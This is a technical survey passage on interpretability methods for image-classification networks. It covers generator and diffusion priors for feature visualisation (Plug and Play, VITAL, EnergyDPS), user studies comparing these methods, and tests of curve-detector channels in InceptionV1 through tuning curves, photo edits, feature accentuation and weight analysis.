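The program uses the generator to turn the code into an image, runs the image through the network under study, and backpropagates the gradient through both networks to the code. The factor 1 − λ shrinks the code slightly at each step, which amounts to a Gaussian prior on codes. The generator learned to reconstruct photographs from 4,096 activations in a late layer of AlexNet. Its training combined three goals: matching the photograph's pixels, matching the activations it produces in another AlexNet layer, and producing images that a discriminator could not distinguish from real ones.

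A search over pixels can change each pixel independently, while a change to a generator's input code alters many pixels together. Let x₁ be the amount of bird in an image and x₂ the amount of branch, and suppose the generator always draws them together, with x₁ = h and x₂ = 0.8h. If a channel prefers birds without branches, with activation a = x₁ − x₂, then a = 0.2h for the generator's images. This still rises with h, so a search over codes produces a bird on a branch, although the branch lowers the activation.

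Real generators are more flexible. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) describes a generator trained on ImageNet that produced ballrooms, jail cells and picnic areas when the target came from a scene classifier. The generator was not trained on such images, so at least part of each scene must have come from the classifier.

The main weakness was a lack of variety. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly every result was a close-up of one plant against a green background. The nine training photographs with the highest activation looked much the same, while random photographs of the class varied far more. The results therefore partly reflected what the class unit responds to most, but they did not show the range of images that it accepts.

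### Plug and Play Generative Networks

To get more variety, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues replaced the Gaussian prior on codes with a learned one and added noise. The update is the three-term Langevin rule from the previous section, applied to codes instead of pixels. For a class y with probability P_y, it is

h_(t+1) = h_t + ε₁ · ∇log P_y(G(h_t)) + ε₂ · (R(h_t) − h_t) + ε₃ · z_t

As before, the ε₁ term favours the target, the ε₂ term represents the prior and the ε₃ term adds noise.

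R is a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove Gaussian noise of variance σ². For small σ, (R(h) − h)/σ² approximates the gradient of log p(h), the prior term that a sampler uses. For example, if codes follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the best denoiser divides its input by 1 + σ². With σ² = 0.01 and h = 2, it returns 1.9802, and the formula gives −1.98, close to the exact gradient of −2.

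A denoiser trained on codes alone gave images no better than the earlier method's. The version with the best images used the generator as part of R, which turned the code into an image and then encoded the image back into a code. Larger values of ε₂ shifted the balance from the classifier towards the prior, which made the images more generic until they no longer showed the class.

The best version used ε₁ = 1, ε₂ = 10^−5 and ε₃ = 10^−17. The noise, set by ε₃, is so small that it has almost no effect. Adding 10^−17 to a code value near 1 leaves it unchanged in 32-bit floating point. In practice the procedure is gradient ascent with a learned prior, and how often different images appear along its path does not give their probabilities under a tilted distribution.

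The method could still reveal several things that activate one unit. An earlier study had labelled channel 196 in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer a face detector. Images synthesised for one unit in that channel included human faces, dog faces and objects that barely resembled faces, such as the windows of a house. The last group is the most informative because a prior that turned everything into a face would not have produced it.

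A learned prior did not remove adversarial images completely. When Nguyen, Clune and colleagues used a captioning network as the target, some images scored highly for a caption although people could not recognise anything in them. The method also did badly on people and giraffes, which were not categories in the generator's training set.

### The same channel in pixel space and in StyleGAN2

Visualising the same channel with and without a generator can show what the generator contributes. For a version of InceptionV1 trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, one search adjusts pixels directly to maximise a channel's mean activation. Another maximises the same mean by searching only the outputs of StyleGAN2, a later generator that produces only portraits if trained only on portraits.

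If the channel responds to eyes, the pixel search will tend to fill the canvas with them, while the StyleGAN2 search can only enlarge a face's two eyes or open them wider. A shape that appears in both images is more likely to come from the channel. The hair, skin and lighting around it in the StyleGAN2 image may come entirely from the generator.

StyleGAN2's outputs are part of pixel space, so the highest activation among them cannot exceed the highest in pixel space. If a StyleGAN2 image activates the channel more than the pixel-optimised image does, the pixel search stopped too early or was heavily regularised. If it activates the channel much less, the generator may be unable to produce the pattern that most activates the channel, or the pixel image may get its extra activation from fine noise.

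### VITAL: matching the activations of photographs

A generator is not the only way to bring in real images. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, search directly in pixel space, but replace the goal of a high activation with the goal of resembling photographs inside the network. The procedure is:

1. Choose reference images. For a class, take 50 random training photographs. For a channel inside the network, cut the training photographs into patches and keep the 50 with the highest average activation, at most one per photograph.
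2. Run the reference images through the network and record the activations in several layers.
3. For each channel, sort every reference image's activations from lowest to highest. Average the lowest values across the images, then the second-lowest values, and so on.
4. Start from a random image, run it through the network and sort its activations in the same way.
5. Change the pixels to reduce the average squared difference between values of equal rank. Shift the image slightly at random and repeat from step 4.

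As an example of sort-matching, suppose a channel has three positions, and its activations are (4, 0, 2) for one reference image and (2, 6, 2) for another. Sorted, they become (0, 2, 4) and (2, 2, 6), and their average is (1, 2, 5). The generated image has the activations (7, 3, 6). Its lowest value should become 1, its middle value 2 and its highest value 5.

| Position | Activation now | Target | Squared difference |
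|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 16 |

The loss is 8, the average of the last column. Each reference image has one strong response, while the generated image has two, and the largest correction applies to the extra one. This is how VITAL discourages the repeated patterns that fill many other visualisations.

Sorting discards positions, so (5, 1, 2) and (2, 5, 1) both give a loss of zero. It also handles each channel separately. The loss doesn't directly require the channels for wheels and windows to respond in the right places relative to each other. This may explain why Görgün and colleagues found ambulances and vacuum cleaners hard to recognise and reported that local details get lost.

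### Relevance weighting

For a channel inside the network, matching activations alone would also copy irrelevant surroundings. If a channel detects beaks but most of its reference patches contain grass, channels in earlier layers that detect grass will also be active, and the resulting image will contain grass.

VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance before sorting. It computes relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the target's activation and divides it backwards among the units that contributed to it. For example, the search has to match 0 for a grass unit with an activation of 6 and a relevance of 0, and 2 for a curved-edge unit with an activation of 4 and a relevance of 0.5. For a concept direction, the propagation starts from the direction's weights instead of one channel.

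Relevance weighting is optional for classes, and the main class results omit it. When Görgün and colleagues applied it to the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the resulting picture showed little besides the cap and the colour of the spores. By their account, pictures made without the weighting, including the main class results, are easier for people to recognise but less faithful to what the network uses.

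### Results and user studies

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with the Fourier method, with MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave, and with DeepInversion, which maximises the class score while matching average activation statistics. The results for ResNet50 were:

| Images | Classified correctly by ResNet50 | FID | Classified correctly by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
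| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

CLIP is a separate network that matches images with text, so the last column measures whether another model recognises the class. VITAL came close to real photographs on this measure, but DeepInversion had the better FID on ResNet50. On another network, DenseNet121, the method with the better FID depended on the features used to compute it. DeepInversion was better with DenseNet121's own features (0.20 against 0.27), and VITAL was better with ResNet50's (79 against 93).

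The accuracy of 99.9% follows almost directly from the method. ResNet50 averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over all positions and computes the class scores as weighted sums of these averages. If the generated image matches the sorted activations, it also matches the averages. Its class scores therefore equal the average scores of the reference photographs, which are nearly always highest for the right class. High accuracy shows that the search succeeded, but it is not independent evidence that the picture explains the class.

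The low accuracies for the Fourier method and MACO are surprising, because both maximise the class score directly. Part of the failure may be because both runs optimised small crops of the image, whereas the evaluation used the whole image.

For 90 channels inside ResNet50, the comparison measured whether the synthesised images activated each channel as strongly as the 50 photographs that activated it most. The score, AUC, is the share of image-photograph pairs in which the synthesised image has the higher activation. VITAL scored 0.56, the Fourier method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. VITAL's images therefore activated their channels about as strongly as the top photographs, although the method does not maximise activation.

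Two user studies tested readability. In one, 58 people did three tasks:

- They rated from 1 to 5 how well a picture matched the name of a class. VITAL received roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods.
- They rated how well a picture of an inner channel matched photographs that activate it. VITAL led MACO by a similar margin.
- They described class pictures in their own words, without a label. A text model compared each description with the true name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the others.

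The task with matching photographs favours VITAL, because it builds its pictures to resemble strongly activating patches and participants judged the same kind of resemblance. Free description is a fairer test, but it covers only classes, and for those the reference photographs already show the named object.

In the other study, 42 people chose between options instead of giving ratings, and the differences between methods were much smaller. Each person judged three inner channels per method. Of the 126 choices for each method, 120 were correct with VITAL (95.2%), 112 with MACO (88.9%) and 110 with the Fourier method (87.3%). For classes, all choices were correct with VITAL and DeepInversion, and three of 42 were wrong with MACO. People rated VITAL's images much clearer, but the clearer images improved answers only slightly.

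### How far the reference images decide the answer

In VITAL's main class results, the loss contains no class score, so the class affects the image only through the choice of photographs. If the weights after the last convolutional layer were changed so that the network labelled every tabby cat a toaster, VITAL would still produce the same tabby from the same photographs, because the activations it matches would not change. The image therefore shows how the layers respond to photographs of tabbies, not what causes the network to classify an image as a tabby.

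Görgün and colleagues tested how sensitive the pictures are to their references by adding photographs from outside the class:

| Added photographs | Correct by ResNet50 | FID | Correct by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 73 | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 87 | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 113 | 47.3% |

ResNet50, the network under study, recognised almost every picture throughout, but the pictures became steadily harder for CLIP to recognise. Their appearance therefore changed with the references in ways that ResNet50's output did not reflect. When the references were random photographs, chosen without regard to class or activation, the pictures became incoherent.

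Other changes mattered less. Photographs from the test set worked nearly as well as training photographs, and CLIP recognised 61.6% of the resulting pictures. With five reference photographs instead of 50, it still recognised 57.6%. VITAL needs someone to select photographs of the right kind, but it evidently does not depend on a few particular ones.

Choosing the reference images can help when a channel is polysemantic. MACO produced a single image for channel 485, which activates strongly for both burritos and dog bodies. Görgün and colleagues grouped the patches that activated the channel most into clusters, then used one cluster at a time as references to get a separate picture of each subject. Both subjects came from the photographs, so this procedure makes known facets easier to see but cannot discover one that the collection lacks.

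### Guiding a diffusion model with EnergyDPS

Most current image generators are diffusion models. They start from pure noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps until an image remains. EnergyDPS, the sampler with which Zhou and colleagues try to draw from the tilted distribution, interferes with every step:

1. Start from Gaussian noise.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate the direction û in which the noisy image x_i becomes more likely.
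3. Use û to predict the finished, noise-free image x̂₀.
4. Run x̂₀ through the network under study and compute how its activation would change if each pixel of x_i changed.
5. Take the ordinary denoising step and add a multiple of this activation gradient.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

The prediction in step 3 is

x̂₀ = (x_i + (1 − ᾱ_i) · û) / √ᾱ_i

where ᾱ_i runs from nearly 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. Step 5 is

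x_(i−1) = ordinary step + ζ_i · β · ∇a(x̂₀)

where ζ_i is a step size and β sets the strength of the tilt.

If a single pixel has the value x_i = 1, with ᾱ_i = 0.64 and û = −1, its predicted clean value is (1 − 0.36)/0.8 = 0.8. If the activation is 3x̂₀, and x̂₀ changes by 0.8 for each unit of x_i, the gradient is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. With ζ_i · β = 0.1, the program adds 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.24 to the value that ordinary denoising would give.

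EnergyDPS has to measure the target's activation on x̂₀ because the network under study was trained on clean photographs, and its activations on heavy noise would mean little. But x̂₀ is an average over all the images the noise could turn into. If a half-finished image could become either a cat, which activates the target, or a car, which doesn't, x̂₀ is a blur of both. The blur may not activate the target at all, and the added gradient is then zero, even though exact sampling would make the cat more likely. Zhou and colleagues prove that an ideal version would sample exactly from the tilted distribution, and acknowledge that EnergyDPS gives up this exactness to work for thousands of features without extra training.

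The EnergyDPS program also switches the guidance off for a step whenever the activation exceeds a preset cap. This avoids extreme images, but the exponential tilt requires images to keep becoming more likely as activation rises, and above the cap they don't. EnergyDPS images are best treated as varied, natural-looking pictures that activate the unit strongly, not as exact samples.

### Steering by prompts and embeddings

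Some earlier methods change the prompt given to a text-to-image model and leave the denoising steps alone. *Diffexplainer* (2024) searches for a soft prompt, a list of vectors in the space where the model represents text, which need not correspond to any words. *DEXTER* (2025) restricts the prompt to real words from CLIP's vocabulary, so people can read the result. Both methods pass the gradient from the activation back through the image and the diffusion model to the prompt.

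A prompt can convey only limited visual detail. *DiG-IN* (2023) points out that someone who wants to know what a unit responds to has no text description to start from, and that finding one is as hard as the original task. The method therefore optimises the diffusion model's starting noise along with its conditioning, so nobody has to tune a prompt.

Zhou and colleagues prove that limiting the search to prompts can only increase the distance from the prior needed to reach a given mean activation. The inequality holds for any limited set of distributions, including those that EnergyDPS can produce, so it does not show how much prompts lose in practice. In their experiments, DEXTER's best image for one feature reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer averaged 15.3 over 100 features, compared with 16.2 for EnergyDPS, so soft prompts can activate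 these features. The remaining question is whether people understand the images.

Vis-Lens avoids searching separately for each image. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, train a small autoencoder on CLIP embeddings, lists of 1,024 numbers that summarise images. Its training places images with high activation near one centre and images with low activation near another, and the stronger the response, the closer to the centre. To raise the activation of an image, the program moves its code z towards the centre μ for high activation:

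z′ = αμ + (1 − α)z

It then decodes z′ into a new embedding, which a diffusion model uses to generate the image. The autoencoder needs training for each target, but after that, generating a new image requires no further search.

Vis-Lens mainly targets regions of the human brain, but Zhao and Wang also tried it on artificial units. The photographs that most activated one unit in a ResNet-50 showed green plants and insects. Vis-Lens produced images that fitted this pattern better and activated the unit more than those of BrainACTIV, a method that moves every embedding along one fixed direction. Vis-Lens also raised the activation of a unit in a vision transformer more than BrainACTIV did, but that unit's concept remained unclear. These examples cover only two units, and no one rated how readable the images were. In a separate test on 100 images, Vis-Lens changed the activations more than an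 ordinary autoencoder of the same kind did, while the results stayed more similar to the originals. Everything passes through CLIP and a fixed generator, so their biases can appear in the images.

### Ratings for 100 DINOv3 features

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on a network from DINOv3, a family trained without labels. They call the network "ResNeXt Large", but it was almost certainly ConvNeXt-Large, a convolutional network. *DINOv3* (2025) presents only vision transformers and ConvNeXt networks, and *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) lists ConvNeXt-Large among the DINOv3 networks. The layer they used has 768 channels at 16 × 16 positions for a 256 × 256-pixel image, which also fits ConvNeXt-Large.

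The targets were 100 randomly chosen features with high activation from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. The raters, four people and two AI models, saw a grid of four images for each feature and method, without the method's name. They described what the images had in common and scored how clear it was from 1 (not visible) to 4 (very clear).

| Rater | EnergyDPS | MACO | DiffExplainer |
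|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.90 | 2.77 | 1.77 |
| Person 2 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| Person 3 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
| Person 4 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 3.09 | 2.57 | 1.90 |

Zhou and colleagues report mean human scores of 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, but the individual scores average 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79, a difference they do not explain. EnergyDPS has the highest average in both sets, while MACO and DiffExplainer swap second and third place. Every rater preferred EnergyDPS, but person 1 saw almost no difference between it and MACO, while person 3 gave MACO nearly the lowest possible score. With only four raters, the size of EnergyDPS's advantage is very uncertain.

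The raters also agreed slightly more in their descriptions for EnergyDPS. The variance of the descriptions, measured with a text model and weighted by the clarity scores, was 0.251, compared with 0.264 for DiffExplainer and 0.292 for MACO.

Two automatic measures of image quality, for which higher is better, point the same way. On QualiCLIP, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. On NRQM it scored 6.78, practically the same as DiffExplainer's 6.75 and well above MACO's 4.49. (The paper's text reverses this comparison and puts EnergyDPS level with MACO.)

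The choice of target mattered about as much as the method. A better prior cannot give a clear picture of a target that mixes unrelated patterns. In a further test scored only by GPT-5.4, EnergyDPS images of single units averaged 2.24, with 28% scoring above 2.5, while images of transcoder features averaged 2.90, with 74% scoring above 2.5.

An EnergyDPS image took 96 seconds on one H100 graphics card, twice as long as MACO and less than half as long as DiffExplainer. Zhou and colleagues list 4,252 seconds for searching ImageNet for dataset examples, but one pass through the dataset can record all 100 features, which would reduce the time to about 43 seconds per feature.

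### A readable image can still mislead

None of the raters knew what the features respond to, so their scores measure how readable the images are. The methods reached similar activations, which makes the comparison fair, but an image can strongly activate a feature and still contain details the feature doesn't respond to.

Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this by making EnergyDPS also match a text description of a great white shark. They kept the feature's activation between 16.1 and 17.7 while increasing the weight of the description. The match with the text rose from 4 to 41, and the content of the images changed drastically. A viewer given only the last image and its activation could not tell how much of the content came from the description. A prior can influence the content in the same way, but less visibly, because nobody writes down what it favours.

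A second experiment replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and NRQM hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a narrow prior can distort the results. But the face model, which is unsuitable for features of general photographs, still scored higher on QualiCLIP than MACO and DiffExplainer did, so a high image-quality score does not show that a prior is suitable.

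Strong guidance can also push images well away from the prior, which then does less to keep them looking ordinary. For one feature, as guidance raised the average activation from 0.001 to 6, 10 and 16, the distance from unguided samples on a standard measure grew from 0.3 to 30, 49 and 65.

Samples at several activation levels can help separate the causes. For one feature, images with low activation showed green courts and painted lines, often without a ball. Images with high activation always showed a tennis ball, but their surroundings varied more. The ball is therefore the better explanation for the highest activations. The court may raise the activation a little by itself, or the diffusion model may have drawn it because tennis photographs usually include one.

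## Testing which visible pattern causes the activation

The tennis-ball samples make it likely that the feature detects the ball, but this remains a guess until somebody tries to refute it. "This channel detects X" is hard to refute as it stands, because it leaves open which images should activate the channel, how strongly, and which result would count against the claim. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten channels of InceptionV1 that seem to detect curves, and split the claim into four:

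- Causality: the curve itself raises the activation, rather than something that tends to accompany curves.
- Generality: curves of many radii, colours, textures and brightnesses activate the channel.
- Purity: no unrelated pattern activates it.
- Family: the ten channels together cover every orientation of a curve.

A channel that responded to curves and also to fur would pass on causality and generality but fail on purity.

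The ten channels are in a layer called mixed3b, and most of the measurements concern channel 379. Its feature visualisation shows a curve in one orientation, with contrasting colours on either side and short lines at right angles to it. Optimising several different images at once also produces only curves. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) goes too far when it argues that such a picture establishes a causal link, because the regulariser and the random start also affect the picture, and it contains at least three candidate patterns: the curve, the colour contrast and the short lines.

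The picture suggests a testable hypothesis that channel 379 responds strongly to any curve in its preferred orientation, and weakly or not at all to straight lines, corners and curves facing the other way.

### Photographs from the whole activation range

The usual first check is to look at the photographs with the highest activation. For channel 379, many of them show clocks, so someone who looked no further might call it a clock detector. The rest of the range also contributes far more to the channel's output than these few photographs do. The channel is active in only 11% of cases, and its positive activations follow an exponential distribution. If their mean is m, then

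share of active cases above km = e^(−k)

share of total activation above km = (1 + k)e^(−k)

With k = 5, 0.7% of cases exceed five times the mean, and they contribute 4% of the channel's total activation. The other 96% or so comes from weaker cases, which a panel of top photographs never includes.

A fairer procedure samples the whole range:

1. Record the channel's values at many positions in many photographs. Take them before the ReLU, so that negative values remain visible.
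2. Divide the range into intervals of equal width and draw the same number of cases at random from each. Gorton uses ten intervals between zero and the highest activation.
3. Cut out the receptive field for each case and hide the activation.
4. Write down what counts as the pattern, then label each patch.
5. Compare the labels with the activations, giving each interval a weight that matches how often it occurs.

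Cammarata labelled more than 800 patches for channel 379 in this way, without seeing their activations. He used four labels: curve, imperfect curve, opposing curve (more than 45 degrees away from the orientation in the visualisation) and unrelated. The labels separated cleanly by activation, and random samples from the range followed the same order:

| Value before ReLU | Typical patches |
|---|---|
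| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the visualisation |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect |
| Near zero | Straight lines, patches without arcs, some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

How selective the channel looks for curves depends on whether activations are weighted by their strength. Strong activations are too rare to see in a plot of frequencies, and most patches classed as curves seem to produce weak activations or none. Cammarata and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by its frequency. If 10% of cases have an activation of 20 and 1% have an activation of 300, the first group adds 2 to the average and the second adds 3, although it is ten times rarer. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the channel's output.

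The purity claim is weakest for the other 45%, which Cammarata and colleagues attribute to labelling mistakes and noisy images. To check this, they multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight. This gives its exact contribution, because a unit's value before the ReLU is the sum of these products plus a constant. They then synthesised images that activate the units with large contributions, which revealed faint curves in many patches without a curve label. However, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages of curves, so he could not always tell whether a faint one was real.

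This check is biased towards confirming the hypothesis. The largest weights come from earlier detectors of curves and lines, so a picture built from weighted contributions will tend to contain curves whatever the patch shows. Labels for the same patches from a second person who didn't know the hypothesis would have been stronger evidence.

Network Dissection, which *Learned Features* explains, automates the labelling of channels. It uses 60,000 images with labels for over 1,000 concepts, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. For each channel, it marks the positions where the activation is in the top 0.5% and scales the marks up to the size of the image. It then divides the area where the marks overlap a concept by the total area the two cover together. A channel counts as a detector for that concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04. If the marks and the concept each cover 100 pixels, they need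 to share only eight. By this test, one VGG network has 95 channels that detect dogs. Passing is weak evidence that a channel detects a concept, and the test excludes all activations below the top 0.5%.

### Tuning curves

Photographs of curves differ in many ways at once, so they cannot show which property causes the activation. A tuning curve, a standard tool in neuroscience, shows how the response changes as the experimenter varies one property of the stimulus.

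Cammarata and colleagues first rotated photographs that activate one of the ten channels. The channel's activation peaked at a preferred angle and fell on both sides in a bell shape, and as it faded, the next channel began to respond. This is good evidence that the channels detect rotated copies of one pattern. But they form a family only loosely, because their preferred angles are unevenly spaced. Even spacing would put them 36 degrees apart, but there are two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other channels that respond to curves in two orientations help fill these gaps.

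Next they drew artificial curves and varied orientation and radius together. The best drawings raised channel 379's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, so a curve can strongly activate the channel without a clock or any other object. Changes in colour and brightness made little difference.

The channel tolerated a wide range of radii, and tighter curves activated it over a wider range of orientations. This is because a tighter arc of the same length contains more directions, so one can rotate it further before no part of it matches the preferred orientation. An arc of length L and radius r turns through L/r radians. An arc 60 pixels long therefore turns through 57 degrees if its radius is 60 pixels and 29 degrees if its radius is 120, while a straight line does not turn at all.

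Straight edges at the right angle also produced a partial response, so the channel might respond to any shape with an edge in the right direction. Cammarata and colleagues tested this with corners made of two straight lines. The activation rose when either line matched the direction of the preferred curve, and was highest when both did. They then rounded the corner in stages, and the highest activation increased at every stage, which would not be expected of a simple edge detector.

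In the same plots, barely visible changes in orientation or radius moved the activation by several standard deviations. The curve hypothesis therefore predicts the average response much better than the response to a single drawing. Averaging each point of a tuning curve over small shifts of the stimulus reduces the risk of mistaking a chance dip for a preference.

Drawn shapes can also be too simple to reveal the pattern a channel detects. From its tuning curves alone, channel 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it actually responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

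### Editing photographs

A drawn curve on a plain background may not affect the activation in the same way as a curve in a photograph. One can test this by editing photographs to remove or add the pattern while changing as little else as possible. Removing the pattern tests whether the activation in that photograph depends on it, and adding it tests whether it is enough to raise the activation.

Clocks show why it helps to edit two things separately. Suppose that a channel has these activations for four versions of one photograph:

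| | Hands and numerals | Blank face |
|---|---|---|
| Round rim | 8 | 7 |
| Square rim | 2 | 1 |

Making the rim round adds 6 to the activation in either column, while adding the hands and numerals adds only 1 in either row, so the round rim is the main cause. If the channel required a complete round clock, only the top-left version would have a high activation.

The edit can affect the result. Zhang and Günther (2026) point out in *FAME* that covering part of an image with a black square introduces sharp edges, while blurring it may leave enough information for a modern network to use. A round grey patch is a bad choice for testing a curve detector because its outline is a curve. Two precautions are to fill the gap in several ways, such as with grey and with texture from elsewhere in the photograph, and to make an edit of the same size where the pattern is absent. If the second edit changes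 the activation just as much, the drop from removing the pattern is weak evidence that the pattern caused the activation.

### Feature accentuation

Choosing an edit requires some idea of what the channel detects in that particular photograph. Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, get such ideas by starting activation maximisation from the photograph instead of from noise. If x₀ is the photograph and h(x) stands for the activations of an early layer, they maximise the average of

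a(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖

over random crops and added noise τ, using 16 versions at each step. The first term strengthens whatever activates the target. The second keeps the image close to the original as the early layer represents it. Both images get the same crop, so the second term does not penalise differences that come only from cropping. The search runs over waves, as in the Fourier method.

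Measuring the distance in pixels instead gave worse results because pixel distance understates how visible fine patterns are. If a plain dark image and a slightly lighter one are a distance of 1 apart, an image with fine stripes in the two shades is only 0.71 from each, because half its pixels match. But viewers notice the faint stripes more than the slight change in overall brightness, and the network's early layers also represent the striped image as the most different of the three. A search that penalises pixel distance therefore covers the background in faint patterns, while the early-layer penalty confines the changes mostly to the relevant object.

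The weight λ needs tuning. If it is too small, invented details spread over the whole picture, and if it is too large, nothing visible changes. For 50 photographs in each of two networks, the useful range depended mainly on the network, so one can set λ once for each network and reuse it across photographs.

Accentuation can suggest why a network made a mistake. InceptionV1 classified a photograph of a barber shop as a truck, and raising the "truck" score turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. In an archery scene classified as a chainsaw, the arrows became its blade and handle.

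A visible change does not prove that the feature was there to begin with. When Hamblin and colleagues raised the "school bus" score on a photograph of an iguana, parts of a bus appeared, although this was one of the classes that the iguana suppressed most. Conversely, a photograph that already activates the target as strongly as possible hardly changes. They therefore hide the changes wherever a heatmap shows little influence on the target. For this they scale the heatmap value u by two percentiles, P₁ and P₂, taken over many photographs:

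visibility = (u − P₁) / (P₂ − P₁), limited to the range 0 to 1

With P₁ = 2 and P₂ = 8, a region with u = 5 is half visible, and one with u = 0.1 is hidden. Scaling each heatmap by its own maximum would make the strongest region fully visible in every photograph, including the one of the iguana.

Hamblin and colleagues also checked whether the network processes accentuated images like ordinary ones. They accentuated 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes towards the right class, then correlated the activations in each layer with those for other photographs from the class. With moderate λ, the accentuated images matched those photographs better than the photographs matched one another, while ordinary feature visualisations matched them poorly. This is evidence against the search merely finding noise. But a high correlation is to be expected, because each image began as a photograph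 of the class and moved towards stronger evidence for it. The correlation also averages over all the activations in a layer, so it could stay high even if the few that drive the target had changed.

Replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, first changed the accentuated images and then left them no different from the photograph, so they do depend on what the network has learned. In a test, people predicted activations only slightly better with accentuated images than with the dataset images that produced the highest activations.

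Accentuation is therefore more useful for proposing a cause than for confirming one. If it turns a curtain into a truck, the next step is to smooth the curtain's wrinkles in the original photograph by hand and see whether the "truck" score falls.

### Looking for strong activation without the pattern

Tuning curves and edits use images that somebody chose or made to test the hypothesis. A harder test is to look for images that activate the channel strongly but lack the pattern.

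One way is to optimise several images together so that they differ from one another. An ordinary visualisation of channel 143 in InceptionV1's mixed4a layer shows eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests that the channel detects the top of a dog's head. When *Feature Visualization* optimised a varied set, some images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, so fur texture was the better hypothesis. Photographs broadly confirmed it, and one that activated the channel showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

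Existing photographs can also provide counterexamples. Another group of InceptionV1 channels responds when one side of the receptive field contains fine detail and the other is smooth. These channels often respond at object edges, because objects in focus tend to have blurred backgrounds. But *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that they also respond where the level of detail changes without any object boundary, so calling them boundary detectors would be wrong.

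A more direct search maximises

a(x) − μc(x)

where c(x) is another network's score for the suspected pattern and μ sets how strongly the search avoids it. For the dog hypothesis, c would be a dog score. The danger is that the optimiser may fool the second network with fine noise and leave the dog in place, so a person has to confirm that the pattern has gone.

Finding no counterexamples in a sample doesn't rule them out. If 50 randomly chosen patches from an activation interval all contain a curve, up to 5.8% of the patches in that interval could still lack one, at the 95% confidence level. Olah and colleagues accept this limitation in *Zoom In*, saying that the curve channels may respond to some other pattern, but only rarely or weakly.

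### Checking the weights

The network's weights provide a check that depends much less on the choice of images. The layer before mixed3b contains simpler curve detectors, each linked to a mixed3b channel by a 5 × 5 grid of weights. Olah and colleagues found that the weights along the shape of the curve were positive for an earlier detector with a similar orientation and negative for one with the opposite orientation. The mixed3b channel thus adds up small pieces of curve in the right places and subtracts pieces that face the other way.

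This arrangement implies that opposing curves should push the channel's value below zero, and the photographs with the most negative values did contain such curves. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) add in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that the pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation. They showed this for four detectors at right angles to one another, chosen for their clean weights.

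If the explanation is right, one should be able to build a curve detector from it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits* by setting the weights by hand. Their artificial channels responded to drawn curves roughly as the trained ones do, across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the proposed mechanism can produce the tuning curves. But a comparison on drawn curves alone cannot rule out that a second pattern also activates the trained channels, which have many small weights that nobody has explained.

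### Curve detectors in a sparse autoencoder

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1. In tests with the same drawn curves, some of their features closely matched the known channels, and others peaked at orientations between the ten that the channels prefer.

A peak in a gap does not by itself show that the network uses the new feature. Suppose two channels have bell-shaped tuning curves 36 degrees apart, each with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. Their sum has a single peak halfway between them, so adding two known detectors can look like finding a third. Such a peak is less likely in the widest gaps, where neighbouring curves overlap less. The weights into the next layer could help, because they would show whether later channels use the new direction.

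Gorton also examined a channel that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the maximum activation of the combined feature fell and those of the other two rose. This suggests that the combined feature existed because the autoencoder had not fully separated the two orientations. The number of patterns found in a channel can therefore depend on a training setting. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic count.

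The results of every test in this section can depend on which copy of the network is used. Gorton found that a popular copy of InceptionV1 handled one type of layer slightly differently from the original, which changed the network's behaviour significantly. A tuning curve from one copy may therefore not match a visualisation from another.

### Finding which pixels matter

Editing the cause of an activation requires knowing where it is in the photograph. It may lie outside the area directly beneath the unit's position in its layer's grid. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet has a 7 × 7 grid, so each position lies over a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, computes importance on this grid and stretches the result over the photograph. Network Dissection stretches its activation maps in the same way.

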